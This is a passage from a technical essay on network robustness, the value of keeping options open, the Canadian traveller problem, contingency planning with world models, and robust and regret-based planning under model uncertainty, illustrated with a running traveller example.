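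That threshold overstates the protection for someone with a particular destination, because both the start and the goal must lie in the surviving region. In the network with four links per node, two randomly chosen nodes can reach each other about 96% of the time before any damage. The figure for two surviving nodes falls to 88% after the loss of a quarter of all nodes, 63% after the loss of half, and 10% after the loss of 70%, which is still short of the threshold.

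### Random failures, attacks and cascades

In a scale-free network, a few nodes have a huge number of links and many have only one or two. The fraction of nodes with k links is proportional to k^−α for some exponent α. Cohen and colleagues showed that when α is 3 or less, the fraction of nodes that must fail at random to break up the network approaches 100% as the network grows. Using an α of about 2.5 for the Internet, they calculated that it would survive the random loss of over 99% of its nodes. In their simulations with α = 3.5, the network collapsed after losing about half its nodes.

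The 99% figure depends on the largest hubs. *Network robustness and fragility* (2000) calculates the same threshold for networks in which nodes with many more than about 100 links are very rare. With an exponent of 2.5, the network survives the loss of just over 80% of its nodes. In both cases, the surviving region becomes sparse long before it disappears.

The same hubs are a weakness when someone chooses which nodes to remove. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), compared a scale-free network with a random one whose links were spread more evenly, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They removed nodes either at random or starting with those that had the most links, and measured the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of nodes at random did not change path lengths, but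 removing the 5% with the most links doubled them. In the more even network, it made little difference which nodes they removed.

They found the same pattern in a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Randomly removing 2.5% of the nodes had no effect on path lengths, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled them, and removing about 3% this way broke the network into disconnected pieces. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up in the same way when the best-connected 6.7% were removed.

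Albert and colleagues reported that the scale-free model network broke up after an attack on 18% of its nodes, and the evenly linked one after losing 28%, whether at random or by attack. The 28% figure is hard to reconcile with Cohen and colleagues' formula, under which a network with four links per node can lose 75% of its nodes at random before breaking up. The contrast between random failure and attack is therefore more reliable than the exact thresholds. Cohen's group also found in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* that attacks do serious damage before the network breaks up.

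Whether closures are random or deliberate matters for the advice to prefer positions from which many roads lead on, because such positions are hubs. A hub is no more likely than any other place to fail at random, but it is an obvious place for a roadblock if someone wants to stop the traveller. Congestion could have a similar effect, since other travellers will also use hubs for their many onward roads.

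A network may also depend on a second network. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, give the example of power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need the power stations for electricity. In their model, each node in one network depends on one node in the other. A node stops working if its partner fails or if it loses contact with the main part of its own network. One failure can therefore disable a partner and cut off some of that partner's neighbours. The neighbours' own partners in the first network then fail too, and the failures can continue back and forth between the networks.

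A single random network needs an average of one link per node to have a large connected region, but two interdependent ones need about 2.46 each. At four links per node, the pair collapses after losing about 39% of nodes at random, compared with 75% for one network alone. In a single network, the largest region shrinks gradually to nothing as losses approach the threshold, but in the pair it still contains about 31% of all nodes at the threshold and then disappears with slightly heavier losses. Hubs no longer help, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

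A traveller could face the same problem if the fuel stations along the roads received their deliveries by those roads. A planner who counted routes on a map that showed only the roads would find many alternatives, but couldn't tell how close the whole system was to failing.

### Why an agent's choices are different

Percolation results apply most directly to two-way links that fail at random, but an agent's moves are often one-way. A traveller who walks up a valley and back returns to the same place with less food and daylight, so in the agent's model this is a different state.

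One-way links make networks more fragile. Newman and colleagues simulated large square grids of one-way streets to find what share must be open for a large region to form in which every place can reach every other. The threshold is about 69.7% when streets alternate in direction, as in Manhattan, and 70.9% and 74.0% for two other patterns with two streets into and two out of every crossing. If a coin toss decides each street's direction, the threshold is 100%, so on a large enough grid any fixed rate of closures breaks long-range connection. Random directions halve the chance that a traveller can use a street in the direction needed, and that chance must still reach 1/2, the threshold for two-way streets. The thresholds were the same when the researchers counted only the places reachable from a starting point, so a traveller who never needs to return faces the same limits.

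*Giant strongly biconnected components of directed networks* (2026) studies a more tightly connected core inside the mutually reachable region. In random one-way networks, a large core of this kind appears at exactly the same threshold as the region itself, though the core is smaller. So once a large mutually reachable region exists, part of it already has some redundancy against bottlenecks.

The agent may not control every move, either. In *Percolation games, probabilistic cellular automata, and the hard-core model*, Holroyd, Marcovici and Martin (2015) studied a game in which two players take turns moving a token one step up or one step right on a square grid. Some squares are traps, which lose the game for the player who moves there, and some are targets, which win it. A lone traveller could keep going forever if traps were rare enough. But Holroyd and colleagues proved that when two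 players both play perfectly, one can always force a win, however rare the traps and targets are. In three or more dimensions, some versions of the game can go on forever, which counts as a draw. *Generalized percolation games on the 2-dimensional square lattice* (2024) extends the analysis to grids where the links themselves may be closed, and points out that an endless open path is necessary for a draw but doesn't guarantee one. An agent in an ordinary MDP faces chance rather than an opponent, but it too may be unable to stay on an open route.

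An agent also has to find an open route, whereas percolation theory only establishes that one exists. In *Routing Complexity of Faulty Networks*, Angel, Benjamini and colleagues counted how many links a searcher must test if it can test only links that touch places it has already reached. On a grid, if enough links are open for a large connected region to exist, the expected number of tests grows only in proportion to the distance to the destination.

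In other networks, an open route can exist but be practically impossible to find. One example is a pair of branching trees, each with n levels, joined at the tips of their branches, with the start at one root and the goal at the other. When more than about 71% of links are open, there is a fair chance that an open route exists. The searcher can easily spread outwards through the first tree, but in the second tree each tip has only one path to the root, and all n links on that path must be open. The number of tests therefore grows like (1/p)^n, where p is the fraction of links that are open. With 80% of links open, this is about 800 for trees of 30 levels and about 5 billion for trees of 100 levels, even though the goal in the larger network is only 200 links away.

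Angel and colleagues found a similar gap in the hypercube, a network used in parallel computers. In an n-dimensional hypercube, each node has n links. Short routes across most of the network survive when the fraction of open links is somewhat above 1/n, but a local search is practical only when it is above about 1/√n. With 20 dimensions, or about a million nodes, these fractions are roughly 5% and 22%. Between them, there are usable routes all around the agent, but it would have to explore a large part of the network to find one. In the double tree, a searcher that can test links anywhere, including near the goal, needs far fewer tests than a local search. A partly correct map might give an agent some of that advantage.

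Besides omitting real roads, a map can show a one-way street pointing in the wrong direction. In *Percolation under Edge-Reversal*, Boguñá and Serrano (2026) studied errors of direction by reversing randomly chosen links in real networks. In a map of San Diego's freeways and ramps with 1,608 nodes, the largest region in which every node could reach every other contained 41.5% of the nodes before any reversals. Reversing 5% of the links reduced that share to 17%, and reversing 10% reduced it to 4%. Many points on a freeway have one way in and one way out, so reversing either link makes the point unreachable or a dead end.

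In a network of 690 yeast genes, linked where one regulates another, the same errors had the opposite effect. The largest group of genes that could all reach one another grew from three genes to about 31% of the network when the link directions were completely random. Most links ran outwards from a few regulating genes, so reversing some of them created return routes.

Boguñá and Serrano could predict from the number of links in and out of each node whether errors would create or destroy a large connected region, but they were less successful at predicting how many errors it would take. For San Diego, the random-network formula predicted that the large connected region would disappear when 27% of links were reversed, but in the real map it had almost disappeared at 10%. A planner who relied on such a formula would have greatly overestimated how many errors a road map could tolerate.

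## When can an agent make use of a spare route?

Reliability theory and percolation theory give the probability that an open route exists. To benefit from that route, an agent has to learn which routes are closed while it can still switch. Decision theorists measure the value of learning this in time by comparing the agent's average payoff with and without the information.

### Choosing before or after learning

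Let m be a model that might be true, a a plan, and v(a, m) the value of that plan if that model is true. An agent that learns which model is true before it chooses can expect

average over m of [max over a of v(a, m)].

An agent that has to choose first can expect

max over a of [average over m of v(a, m)].

The plan a* has the highest average value across the models. In each model, the best plan is worth at least as much as a*, so the average of those best values is at least as high as the average for a*. The two averages are equal if a* is the best plan in every model that might be true. Otherwise the first is higher, and the difference is the value of flexibility.

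For a traveller who has reached the junction, the plans are the three roads. With a closure rate of 0.1, a traveller who sees which roads are open gets 84.9 points on average. One who has to pick a road blindly gets 100 × 0.9 − 15 = 75, because two of the three roads might as well not exist. The gap is 9.9 points. If the traveller learns which roads are open with probability q, and otherwise picks blindly, the junction is worth

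75 + 9.9q.

The pass is worth 80, so the junction is better only if q, the traveller's chance of hearing about a closure in time, is above about 0.51. If the closure rate is 0.2, a q of about 0.26 is enough. If the rate is 0.05, even being certain to hear in time doesn't quite make up for the junction's extra 5 points.

Chávez and Shachter define the flexibility value of a first commitment in much the same way, but they allow for imperfect information and the expense of acting on it. By their figures, if the forecaster is right less than about 84% of the time, the party host would do better to commit to an outdoor party than to start on the porch and wait for a forecast.

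### Quasi-option value

Economists apply this reasoning to decisions that nobody can undo, such as flooding a valley. Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, introduced the idea of quasi-option value in 1974. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the decision-maker is uncertain, can't reverse the commitment and has a chance to learn more.

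Fisher and Hanemann (1985) set out a two-period version in *Quasi-Option Value*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dam built now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period and, with equal probability, either a benefit of 60 or a loss of 40 in the second. The expected value of building now is 10 + 10 = 20. If the planner waits but learns nothing, building later is worth 10. If she waits and learns which case holds, she builds only in the good case, so waiting is worth 30. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, 30 − 10 = 20. A planner who counts the chance to learn will therefore wait, whereas one who ignores it will compare 20 with 10 and build now.

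But waiting isn't always right. If the first-period benefit were 25, building now would be worth 35, and the planner should build even though she can't undo it and would have learned more by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note partly to correct an economist who had confused quasi-option value with the net advantage of waiting, which can be negative. They agree with him that a correct analysis of the decision already includes quasi-option value, so it shouldn't be added at the end as a separate benefit. Quasi-option value corrects the common mistake in cost–benefit analysis of replacing uncertain quantities with their averages before working out what a later decision-maker would do.

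Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value also differs from the value of the information to the planner. In the dam example, the information is worth only 10, because it raises the value of her best choice from 20 to 30. Hanemann added that some of his conclusions change when the planner can develop part of a site instead of all or none of it.

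All this assumes that the planner will get new information whether or not they build. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with cases in which the planner can get it only by building. For example, oil companies may have to drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, which strengthens the case for some development. Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are less common in conservation decisions, where the main doubts are about environmental damage, which researchers can study without building anything. Travellers, like the oil companies, often have to act to get information. If they can find out whether a road is open only by walking along it, they learn nothing by waiting at the junction.

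### When better information reduces flexibility

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, relate the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive. They use this to explain why people hold assets they can quickly spend and delay investments they can't reverse. In the running example, q is the amount of information, and each increase of 0.1 in q adds about one point to the junction's value. It adds nothing to the pass's value, because a traveller who has taken the pass has no choices left.

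Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that the prospect of better information can turn an agent against any wholly irreversible choice but never towards it. Information from one source is better than information from another if every possible decision-maker would do at least as well with it.

The result can fail when the first choice is a matter of degree. Let x be the amount chosen first, and let J(x, ξ) be the best expected value the agent can still achieve if later information leaves it with beliefs ξ. Epstein's condition concerns the slope of J in x, which is the value of a little more x given those beliefs. If the slope is a convex function of ξ, better information makes the agent choose a larger x. If it is concave, better information makes the agent choose a smaller x. If it is neither, the effect can go either way. Better information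 has these effects because it spreads the agent's possible later beliefs further apart, which raises the average slope in the convex case and lowers it in the concave case.

In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to keep and how much to pave for highways. An extra acre of farmland has value later if she turns out to have paved too much, but none if she wants still more highway, since she can pave it then. This makes the slope convex, so a planner who expects to learn more will keep more farmland.

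Saving is different, because the prospect of better information can either raise or lower it. Epstein found that the direction depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly a person dislikes gambles with a given share of their wealth. Better information raises savings if this measure is below 1, lowers them if it is above 1, and leaves them unchanged if it is exactly 1. Savings keep later choices open, and information makes them more useful, but it also makes the future look better, so the person can afford to spend more today.

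Suppose someone spreads her wealth over three periods, and money saved from the second to the third either quadruples or shrinks to a quarter. Nothing else earns interest, and she values all periods equally. With a relative risk aversion of 2, she saves 71.1% of her wealth in the first period, or 70.3% if she expects to learn the return before deciding how much to save in the second. With a risk aversion of 0.5, expecting to learn the return raises her first-period savings from 71.9% to 73.8%. The effect is small in both cases, but its direction depends on her risk aversion. For the same reason, a traveller who expects good information about the roads might pack less spare food.

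Epstein also found no general link between the effect of learning sooner and the effect of being less uncertain at the start. So an agent can't decide how much flexibility to keep based only on how uncertain it is now. It also has to estimate how much of that uncertainty will be gone by its next choice.

### Finding closed roads on arrival

An agent that learns a route is closed only after choosing it can still use a spare if going back loses few points. Suppose a traveller at the junction gets no warning but can return there from a closed road for c points. The first road is closed with probability 0.1, and the first two are both closed with probability 0.01, so the traveller loses 0.11c points on average by returning. The junction is then worth 84.9 − 0.11c, which is more than the pass is worth as long as c is below about 44.

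Computer scientists study larger versions of this task as the Canadian traveller problem, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1991. The traveller has a map showing every road and its length, but some roads are blocked. She learns that a road is blocked only when she reaches one end of it. The aim is to find a strategy that gets her to the goal without too much walking.

The best strategy is hard to compute. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that the worst-case version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Bar-Noy and Schieber later found that the problem becomes manageable if the number of possible blockages is fixed in advance, as *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* (2024) recounts.

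The problem stays hard even when the traveller knows the probability that each road is blocked. *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants* (Fried, Shimony and colleagues, 2012) proves that this version is PSPACE-complete too, and that even the best first move is hard to find. In the paper's simplest construction, the traveller must eventually choose between two roads, only one of which is open. She can be sure which one only if her earlier path took her past the right set of other roads. Planning that path is as hard as solving a difficult class of logic puzzles, so a large part of the difficulty is deciding which roads to look at.

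Finding the best plan is easy when the possible routes share no roads, as with the three roads from the junction. If the traveller can also spend effort checking a distant road before walking to it, planning those checks can lead to a better result, but finding the best plan becomes hard even for these routes.

### How far a traveller may have to walk

The usual measure of a strategy is its competitive ratio, which is the distance walked divided by the distance the traveller would have walked had she known about every blockage. Westphal proved in 2009 that with up to k blockages, no strategy that avoids random choices can guarantee a ratio below 2k + 1. Beaudou, Bergé and colleagues (2024), in *The Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted and arbitrarily weighted outerplanar graphs*, describe the network behind the proof. It has k + 1 identical roads from the start to the goal, which never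 meet in between. If k of them are blocked just before the goal, then in the worst case the traveller walks along all k blocked roads and back before trying the open one, covering 2k + 1 road lengths instead of one. With three roads and two blockages, she walks five times as far as she needed to.

A strategy called Reposition matches this bound on any network. After each blockage, the traveller returns to the start and takes the shortest route not yet known to be blocked. That route is never longer than the shortest open route, so each of the k failed attempts adds at most twice the shortest open route's length, and the final attempt adds at most that length once.

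The traveller could instead continue from wherever she is along the shortest remaining route, but on some networks the ratio for this "greedy" rule grows exponentially with k. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko, 2026) shows that the rule can also do badly on an ordinary street grid. In the paper's example, the goal is three blocks away and a detour to the south would take five blocks. The traveller turns north at the first blockage and keeps going north because the way across is blocked at each corner. With 50 blockages, she walks 101 blocks.

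Chernyshev and colleagues designed a strategy that avoids this by setting a distance limit and doubling it each time it runs out. On street grids without large holes, its ratio grows only in proportion to √k, and they proved that no strategy without random choices can do fundamentally better. Their worst-case grid with 100 blockages forces a ratio of at least 10, compared with 201 for 101 separate roads. Cross-streets therefore help a traveller who learns of blockages late, provided she doesn't go too far in one direction.

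These worst-case ratios assume that some route is open and that the traveller can always walk back. Neither assumption is safe for an agent that could fall through ice.

### Planning to look first

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) tests when planning for later choices helps a trained agent. A latent world model is a neural network that predicts a compressed description of what a camera will show next. Planners that use these models usually predict a single future for each sequence of actions and choose the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

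Chowdhury and colleagues give an example with two doors, one of them locked at random. The route through either door takes 10 steps, but an agent that tries the locked one first needs 8 more. Guessing therefore takes 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked requires a 2-step detour, for a total of 12. A planner that considers only fixed sequences of actions skips the detour, because a fixed sequence can't depend on what the switch shows.

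A planner called CoLaP samples eight possible futures for each plan and scores them by the expected time to the goal. It also lets a plan branch. After one or two steps, it sorts the sampled futures into two groups by what the agent would see, and for each group it can keep the original plan or switch to an alternative.

They proved that branching never lowers the calculated value of a plan, for the same reason that choosing after learning never does. It adds nothing if one continuation is best for both groups, as when every future at the branching point has either already ended in an irreversible failure or reached the same state. So branching helps only if, before the irreversible outcome, the agent sees something that changes what it should do next.

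The locked-door task simulates the example with two rooms. When the agent touches the switch or stands next to a door, lamps light up to show which door is locked. The other tasks in the table contain a danger that gives no warning. Each figure is the success rate over 200 episodes.

| Task | Model used for planning | Fixed sequences | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door | True simulator | 59.0% | 87.0% |
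| Locked door | Learned | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| Thin ice | True simulator | 100% | 100% |
| Thin ice | Learned | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Cracked floor at one of two doors | Learned | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| Robot arm, narrow danger zone | Learned | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Robot arm, wide danger zone | Learned | 89.5% | 90.5% |

The clearest evidence comes from the locked door with the true simulator, where the planner has no model errors. The branching planner visited the switch in 73.5% of episodes, and the fixed-sequence planner never did. Branching succeeded in 59 episodes where fixed sequences failed, and fixed sequences succeeded in 3 where branching failed.

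Both planners replanned after every step, so both could react if the lamps lit up. Only the branching planner valued the lamps' information in advance and went to get it. An agent that merely replans when something goes wrong can therefore miss much of the value of its spare routes.

The evidence is weaker with the learned model. Another planner without branching, which generated different futures by randomly switching off parts of the network, reached 68.5% on the locked door. That is only 2.5 points behind CoLaP, and both results varied by more than this between runs. CoLaP's 12-point advantage over fixed sequences in the table may also be partly due to a difference in settings. Chowdhury and colleagues report that both planners used eight futures, but in the same comparison, their fixed-sequence results on the four dangerous tasks are identical to those they give elsewhere for 32 futures.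 With a second learned world model, CoLaP solved the locked-door task 56% of the time.

Across the study's nine tasks, CoLaP had the highest average success rate, at 66.8%, compared with 45.4% for the world model's published planner. But it failed at some tasks that involved moving objects. In one, the safe route around a pit first led away from the goal, and CoLaP, which looked only five steps ahead, succeeded 13.5% of the time. The published planner pushed straight across the pit and succeeded 37.5% of the time.

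### Errors that give no warning

On the four dangerous tasks, branching added only 1 to 4 points, because the agent saw nothing before the accident that could have changed its plan. The gain rose to as much as 17 points when the planners used 32 futures, which the proposition about branching doesn't explain. Other parts of the planner mattered more. Success fell by 17.5 to 26.5 points when the researchers replaced the sampled futures with a single prediction. It fell by 15 to 41 points when they replaced expected time with distance to the goal, since a fallen agent may be close to the goal but can never reach it.

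Planning from a single prediction is risky because the prediction averages the possible outcomes. Chowdhury and colleagues prove this with two imaginary worlds. Crossing always works in one and sometimes ends in a fall in the other, but the average predicted result is the same. A planner given only the average must act the same way in both worlds, so it will lose time in at least one of them, however long it searches.

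Spare routes don't solve this problem. A traveller at the junction who gets no warning and can't turn back has q = 0, so the junction is worth 75 points and the pass 80. Since she can't switch, she should choose the way whose single best road is most likely to be open, after accounting for the points lost on each way. Whether to go round the ice is the same kind of decision, because the agent has to make it before setting out.

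CoLaP could make that decision because its training data included accidents. Without them, the planner would have had no reason to go round the ice. Its sampler learned from episodes in which some agents fell through the ice and others crossed safely. Its estimate of time to the goal treated falls as permanent because no agent in the data recovered from one. When the researchers raised the chance of falling during a crossing from 50% to 75% without retraining the planner, it still succeeded in 93.5% of episodes.

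## Do robust planning methods favour positions with many routes?

CoLaP went round the thin ice because its training data included falls. Without such data, a planner may only be able to put the chance of a fall between, say, 0 and 50%. Robust planning is designed for this situation. The planner collects every model it treats as possible into an uncertainty set and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over that set. Engineers developed the idea as robust control, and researchers have applied it to MDPs since the 1970s.

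Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the problem as

max over π of [min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)],

where R(π, P) is the expected discounted reward of policy π if the true transition probabilities are P, and 𝒫 is the uncertainty set. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, give the version that a planner solves state by state, the robust Bellman equation:

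V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′)V(s′)].

This equation for the value of a state differs from the ordinary one only in its inner minimum, which selects the least favourable probabilities the planner considers possible for the chosen action. In tests on two benchmark tasks with a wrong model, Shazman and colleagues' robust planner had far fewer catastrophic failures than a standard planner of the same type.

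The equation has no term for the number of routes, so a robust planner will prefer a position with many routes only if they improve its worst case.

### How many roads can close at once

Researchers often describe the inner minimum as the move of an imaginary opponent, nature, that knows the policy and picks the worst model in the set. Suppose nature may close any one road in the example of the pass and the junction. If the traveller goes by the pass, nature closes the only road from there, so the pass is worth −10. If she goes by the junction, two roads stay open, so the junction is worth 85. The values are the same if nature may close two roads. If it may close all of them, the junction is worth −15. The traveller then can't reach the goal either way, so she should choose the pass, which loses fewer points.

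Whether spare routes matter therefore depends on the uncertainty set. They are decisive while nature's limit is below the minimum cut of three, but make no difference once it reaches three.

Most robust MDP methods can't represent a limit of one or two closures, because they assume rectangularity. In its strictest form, rectangularity means that the worst case is chosen separately for each state and action. A rectangular set contains every combination of these possibilities, so if each road could be closed, the set includes a model in which all the roads are closed. A traveller who uses such a set for her four roads will choose the pass, even if she thinks it very unlikely that more than one road is closed.

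Planners accept this assumption because it makes the calculation manageable. Grand-Clément shows that without it, even finding the worst-case result of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The proof shows that a fast method for this task could also quickly decide whether a network has a round trip that visits every place exactly once, which is a well-known hard problem.

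Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, proposed limiting how many times the environment may depart from the planner's best estimate. A limit of zero gives ordinary planning, and a large enough limit gives the rectangular case. They justify a small limit by showing that many independent errors are unlikely to happen together. By their formula, if each of 100 states has an independent 2% chance of departing from the estimate, there is at least a 99% chance that no more than eight do.

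The difficulty of the calculation depends on when nature chooses. If it fixes all its departures in advance and the agent never observes them, finding the best policy is NP-hard, though it becomes manageable if only the rewards are uncertain. If nature chooses as the journey unfolds and the agent sees each departure afterwards, the planner can solve the problem by adding a counter to the state:

V(s, d) = max over a of min[value if nature keeps to the estimate, with d departures left; value if nature departs from it, with d − 1 left].

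Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter pilot who can see whether a storm has broken out. Once the counter reaches the maximum number of departures, the agent plans as if the rest of its map were exact. This is reasonable if road closures are independent, but if one storm closes several roads, a first closure should make the traveller more worried about the others.

### Uncertain closure rates

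Suppose instead that nature can set only each road's closure rate, anywhere from 0 to 0.2, and that chance then closes the roads independently. In the worst case, every road has a rate of 0.2, so the pass is worth 70 and the junction 85 − 100 × 0.2³ = 84.2. The junction wins easily even though this set is rectangular, because nature can't make the closures coincide. A robust planner with a set of this kind will choose the junction if the highest possible closure rate is anywhere between about 5% and 97%.

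The result changes if the planner limits each road's closure rate but makes no assumption about how closures are correlated. In the worst case, all three roads from the junction then close together, with probability 0.2. This makes the junction worth 65, 5 points less than the pass. The gap is the same whatever the maximum closure rate, so the extra roads add no value.

Shazman and colleagues' uncertainty sets have a similar effect. They let nature move up to a share ρ of the estimated probability from some outcomes to others. If the traveller learns the state of all three roads on arriving at the junction, nature can move a share ρ from the outcomes in which she can go on to the one in which every road is closed. This takes 100ρ points off the junction, and the same move takes as many off the pass. The pass therefore stays 5 points ahead if the map shows every road as open, and the junction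 stays 4.9 points ahead if the map gives each road an independent 10% chance of closure. Robust planning with this set ranks the two places just as ordinary planning does, unless ρ is large enough to reduce the chance of success to zero.

These three sets can all describe a traveller who thinks any one road has up to a 20% chance of being closed. They differ in what they assume about roads being closed at the same time, and a planner may make that assumption without noticing by choosing a convenient mathematical form.

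Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, tried to make the assumption explicit. They argue that rectangular sets are too pessimistic when a few common factors drive outcomes in many states. In their model, the probabilities for each state and action are a fixed mixture of a small number of factors, and the worst case is taken over each factor separately. This lets the planner relate errors in different states while keeping the problem solvable. In their two numerical examples, the resulting policy had a better worst case than one computed with rectangular sets, and also did better on the estimated model.

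Linking the roads through common factors can help or hurt the junction. If snow closes the high roads, floods close the low ones, and the two never happen together, some roads stay open even in the worst case and the junction keeps its advantage. It loses that advantage if a single factor can close all its roads.

### The value of learning which model is true

Grand-Clément proves that an optimal robust policy is also an optimal ordinary policy for one particular worst-case model if the uncertainty set meets three conditions. The set must be rectangular (which here requires only that the model can vary independently from state to state), convex (any mixture of two models in the set is also in the set) and closed (it includes its boundary). Under these conditions, a robust planner acts like an expected-utility maximiser who believes the worst-case model. In the case with independent closures,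 this means acting as if the closure rate were certainly 0.2. Robust planning then adds no separate preference for flexibility, and it favours the junction only because the junction is the better choice at that rate.

The same theorem limits the value of learning. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 and the other to a state that gives nothing. After either, the agent returns to the start and chooses again. Suppose the uncertainty set contains just two models, which differ in which action leads to the reward. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that tosses a coin every time can guarantee about 2.37 points. If it tosses a coin once, sees what happens and then sticks to the better action, it can guarantee about 4.29.

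If the set also contains every mixture of the two models, it includes one in which both actions succeed half the time. An agent has nothing to learn in that model, so 2.37 is the most that any policy can guarantee. Whenever the theorem's conditions hold, an agent can't guarantee more by remembering its whole history than by looking only at its present state.

A traveller at the junction can still react to a closed road, because the state of the roads is part of her present situation. But a robust planner may place no value on a route she could use only after learning, over several journeys, which of her maps is correct.

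### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Robust planners can also judge a policy by its regret. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, define a policy's regret in a given model as the best value available in that model minus the policy's value. A planner who minimises worst-case regret chooses the policy whose largest regret, over all the models in the set, is smallest. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, recommend this rule for finding robust policies that are not overly cautious. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) also criticises planning for the worst-case value as overly cautious.

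The table applies both rules to the running example.

| Roads that may be closed | Worst-case value: pass | Worst-case value: junction | Worst-case regret: pass | Worst-case regret: junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 85 | 0 | 5 |
| Any one or two | −10 | 85 | 95 | 5 |
| Any one or two, or all four | −10 | −15 | 95 | 5 |
| Any combination | −10 | −15 | 95 | 105 |

The rules lead to different choices in the third row. Its uncertainty set contains maps with a few mistakes and one map of the wrong valley, where none of the roads exist. The worst-case value depends entirely on the wrong valley. Both choices fail there, but the pass loses 5 points less, so the worst-case rule favours the pass. Regret gives the wrong valley little weight because no choice would have helped there, so the maps with a few mistakes decide the result, and they favour the junction. Regret is therefore the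 more sensible rule when the uncertainty set includes a disaster that no plan would survive.

In the last row, regret also favours the pass. If the road from the pass is open and the three from the junction are closed, a traveller at the junction gets 105 points less than she could have. This combination is unlikely if closures are independent, but neither rule depends on how likely a model is. Averaging over the possibilities does, and at an independent closure rate of 10% it gives values of 80 for the pass and 84.9 for the junction. But averaging requires the probabilities that a robust planner hopes to do without.

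Lutz and colleagues also study a planner who can prepare several policies and choose between them once the true model is known. Their example is a rescue team preparing for a natural disaster. The team won't know which routes are blocked until an on-site assessment before the mission. Training for every possible layout would take too long, so the team prepares k strategies. Finding the best set is NP-hard even when k is 1. Across the benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero.

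In the last row of the table, a traveller with one plan faces a regret of at least 95. If she prepares for both ways and hears which roads are open before she sets out, her regret is zero. As with spare roads, adding a second plan helps most, and she benefits from it only if she hears in time.

### Putting a price on distrust

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent replaced the fixed boundary of the uncertainty set with a penalty. Nature may choose any probabilities Q, but the planner adds a penalty to the value of the plan that grows as Q moves away from the planner's own probabilities P. A plan with uncertain payoff v is then worth

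min over Q of [E_Q(v) + θ × D(Q, P)] = −θ × ln E_P[exp(−v/θ)],

where E_Q and E_P are averages under the two sets of probabilities, and D is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A high θ means that the planner trusts the model. With a closure rate of 10% and θ at 50 points, the pass is worth about 65 and the junction about 85.

The right-hand side is also the certain equivalent for someone with constant risk aversion 1/θ, so this approach behaves like Shachter and Mandelbaum's stretching of outcomes. The junction ranks above the pass until θ falls to about 1.1, when the planner is close to assuming the worst. The approach also has the same limitation, because if the map shows every road as certainly open, the pass ranks above the junction at every θ.

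### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

Real-options theory suggests that keeping options open is more valuable when there is more uncertainty. Economists have found that this depends on the kind of uncertainty. They call it "risk" when the probabilities are known, and "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, when no single set of probabilities is agreed or trusted. Many also call the second kind "ambiguity".

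Suppose a worker can accept a job now or wait for one more offer. The next offer will be worth 70 or 30 with equal probability, and she can refuse it and fall back on something worth 40. Waiting is worth (70 + 40)/2 = 55, so 55 is her reservation wage, the least a job must be worth for her to accept it now. If the next offer is instead worth 90 or 10, the average offer is the same but the risk is greater. Waiting is now worth (90 + 40)/2 = 65, because the better offer has improved and she can still refuse the worse one.

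If the offers are again 70 and 30, but she knows only that the chance of the better one is between 30% and 70%, planning for the worst case means assuming 30%. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49, so her reservation wage falls from 55 to 49. Greater doubt about the probabilities therefore makes her settle sooner, whereas greater risk makes her search longer.

Nishimura and Ozaki (2001, *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty*; published in 2004 as *Search and Knightian uncertainty*) proved this contrast in a general model of job search. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2007) found the same for investments that a firm can't undo. More risk raises the value of the opportunity to invest, and more Knightian uncertainty lowers it.

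This is a problem for the argument that an agent should keep options open because it doubts its model. An agent that suspects its probabilities are wrong faces something closer to Knightian uncertainty than to risk. If it plans for the worst case, its doubts can make it give up options sooner.

Miao and Wang (2011) qualify this result in *Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise*. They found that ambiguity can hasten or delay a commitment, depending on whether it mainly affects the payoff from waiting or from committing. In the job example, only waiting was ambiguous. Suppose that the job on offer today seems to be worth 55 but could be worth anything from 45 to 65. A cautious worker would treat it as worth 45 and wait, since waiting is worth 49.

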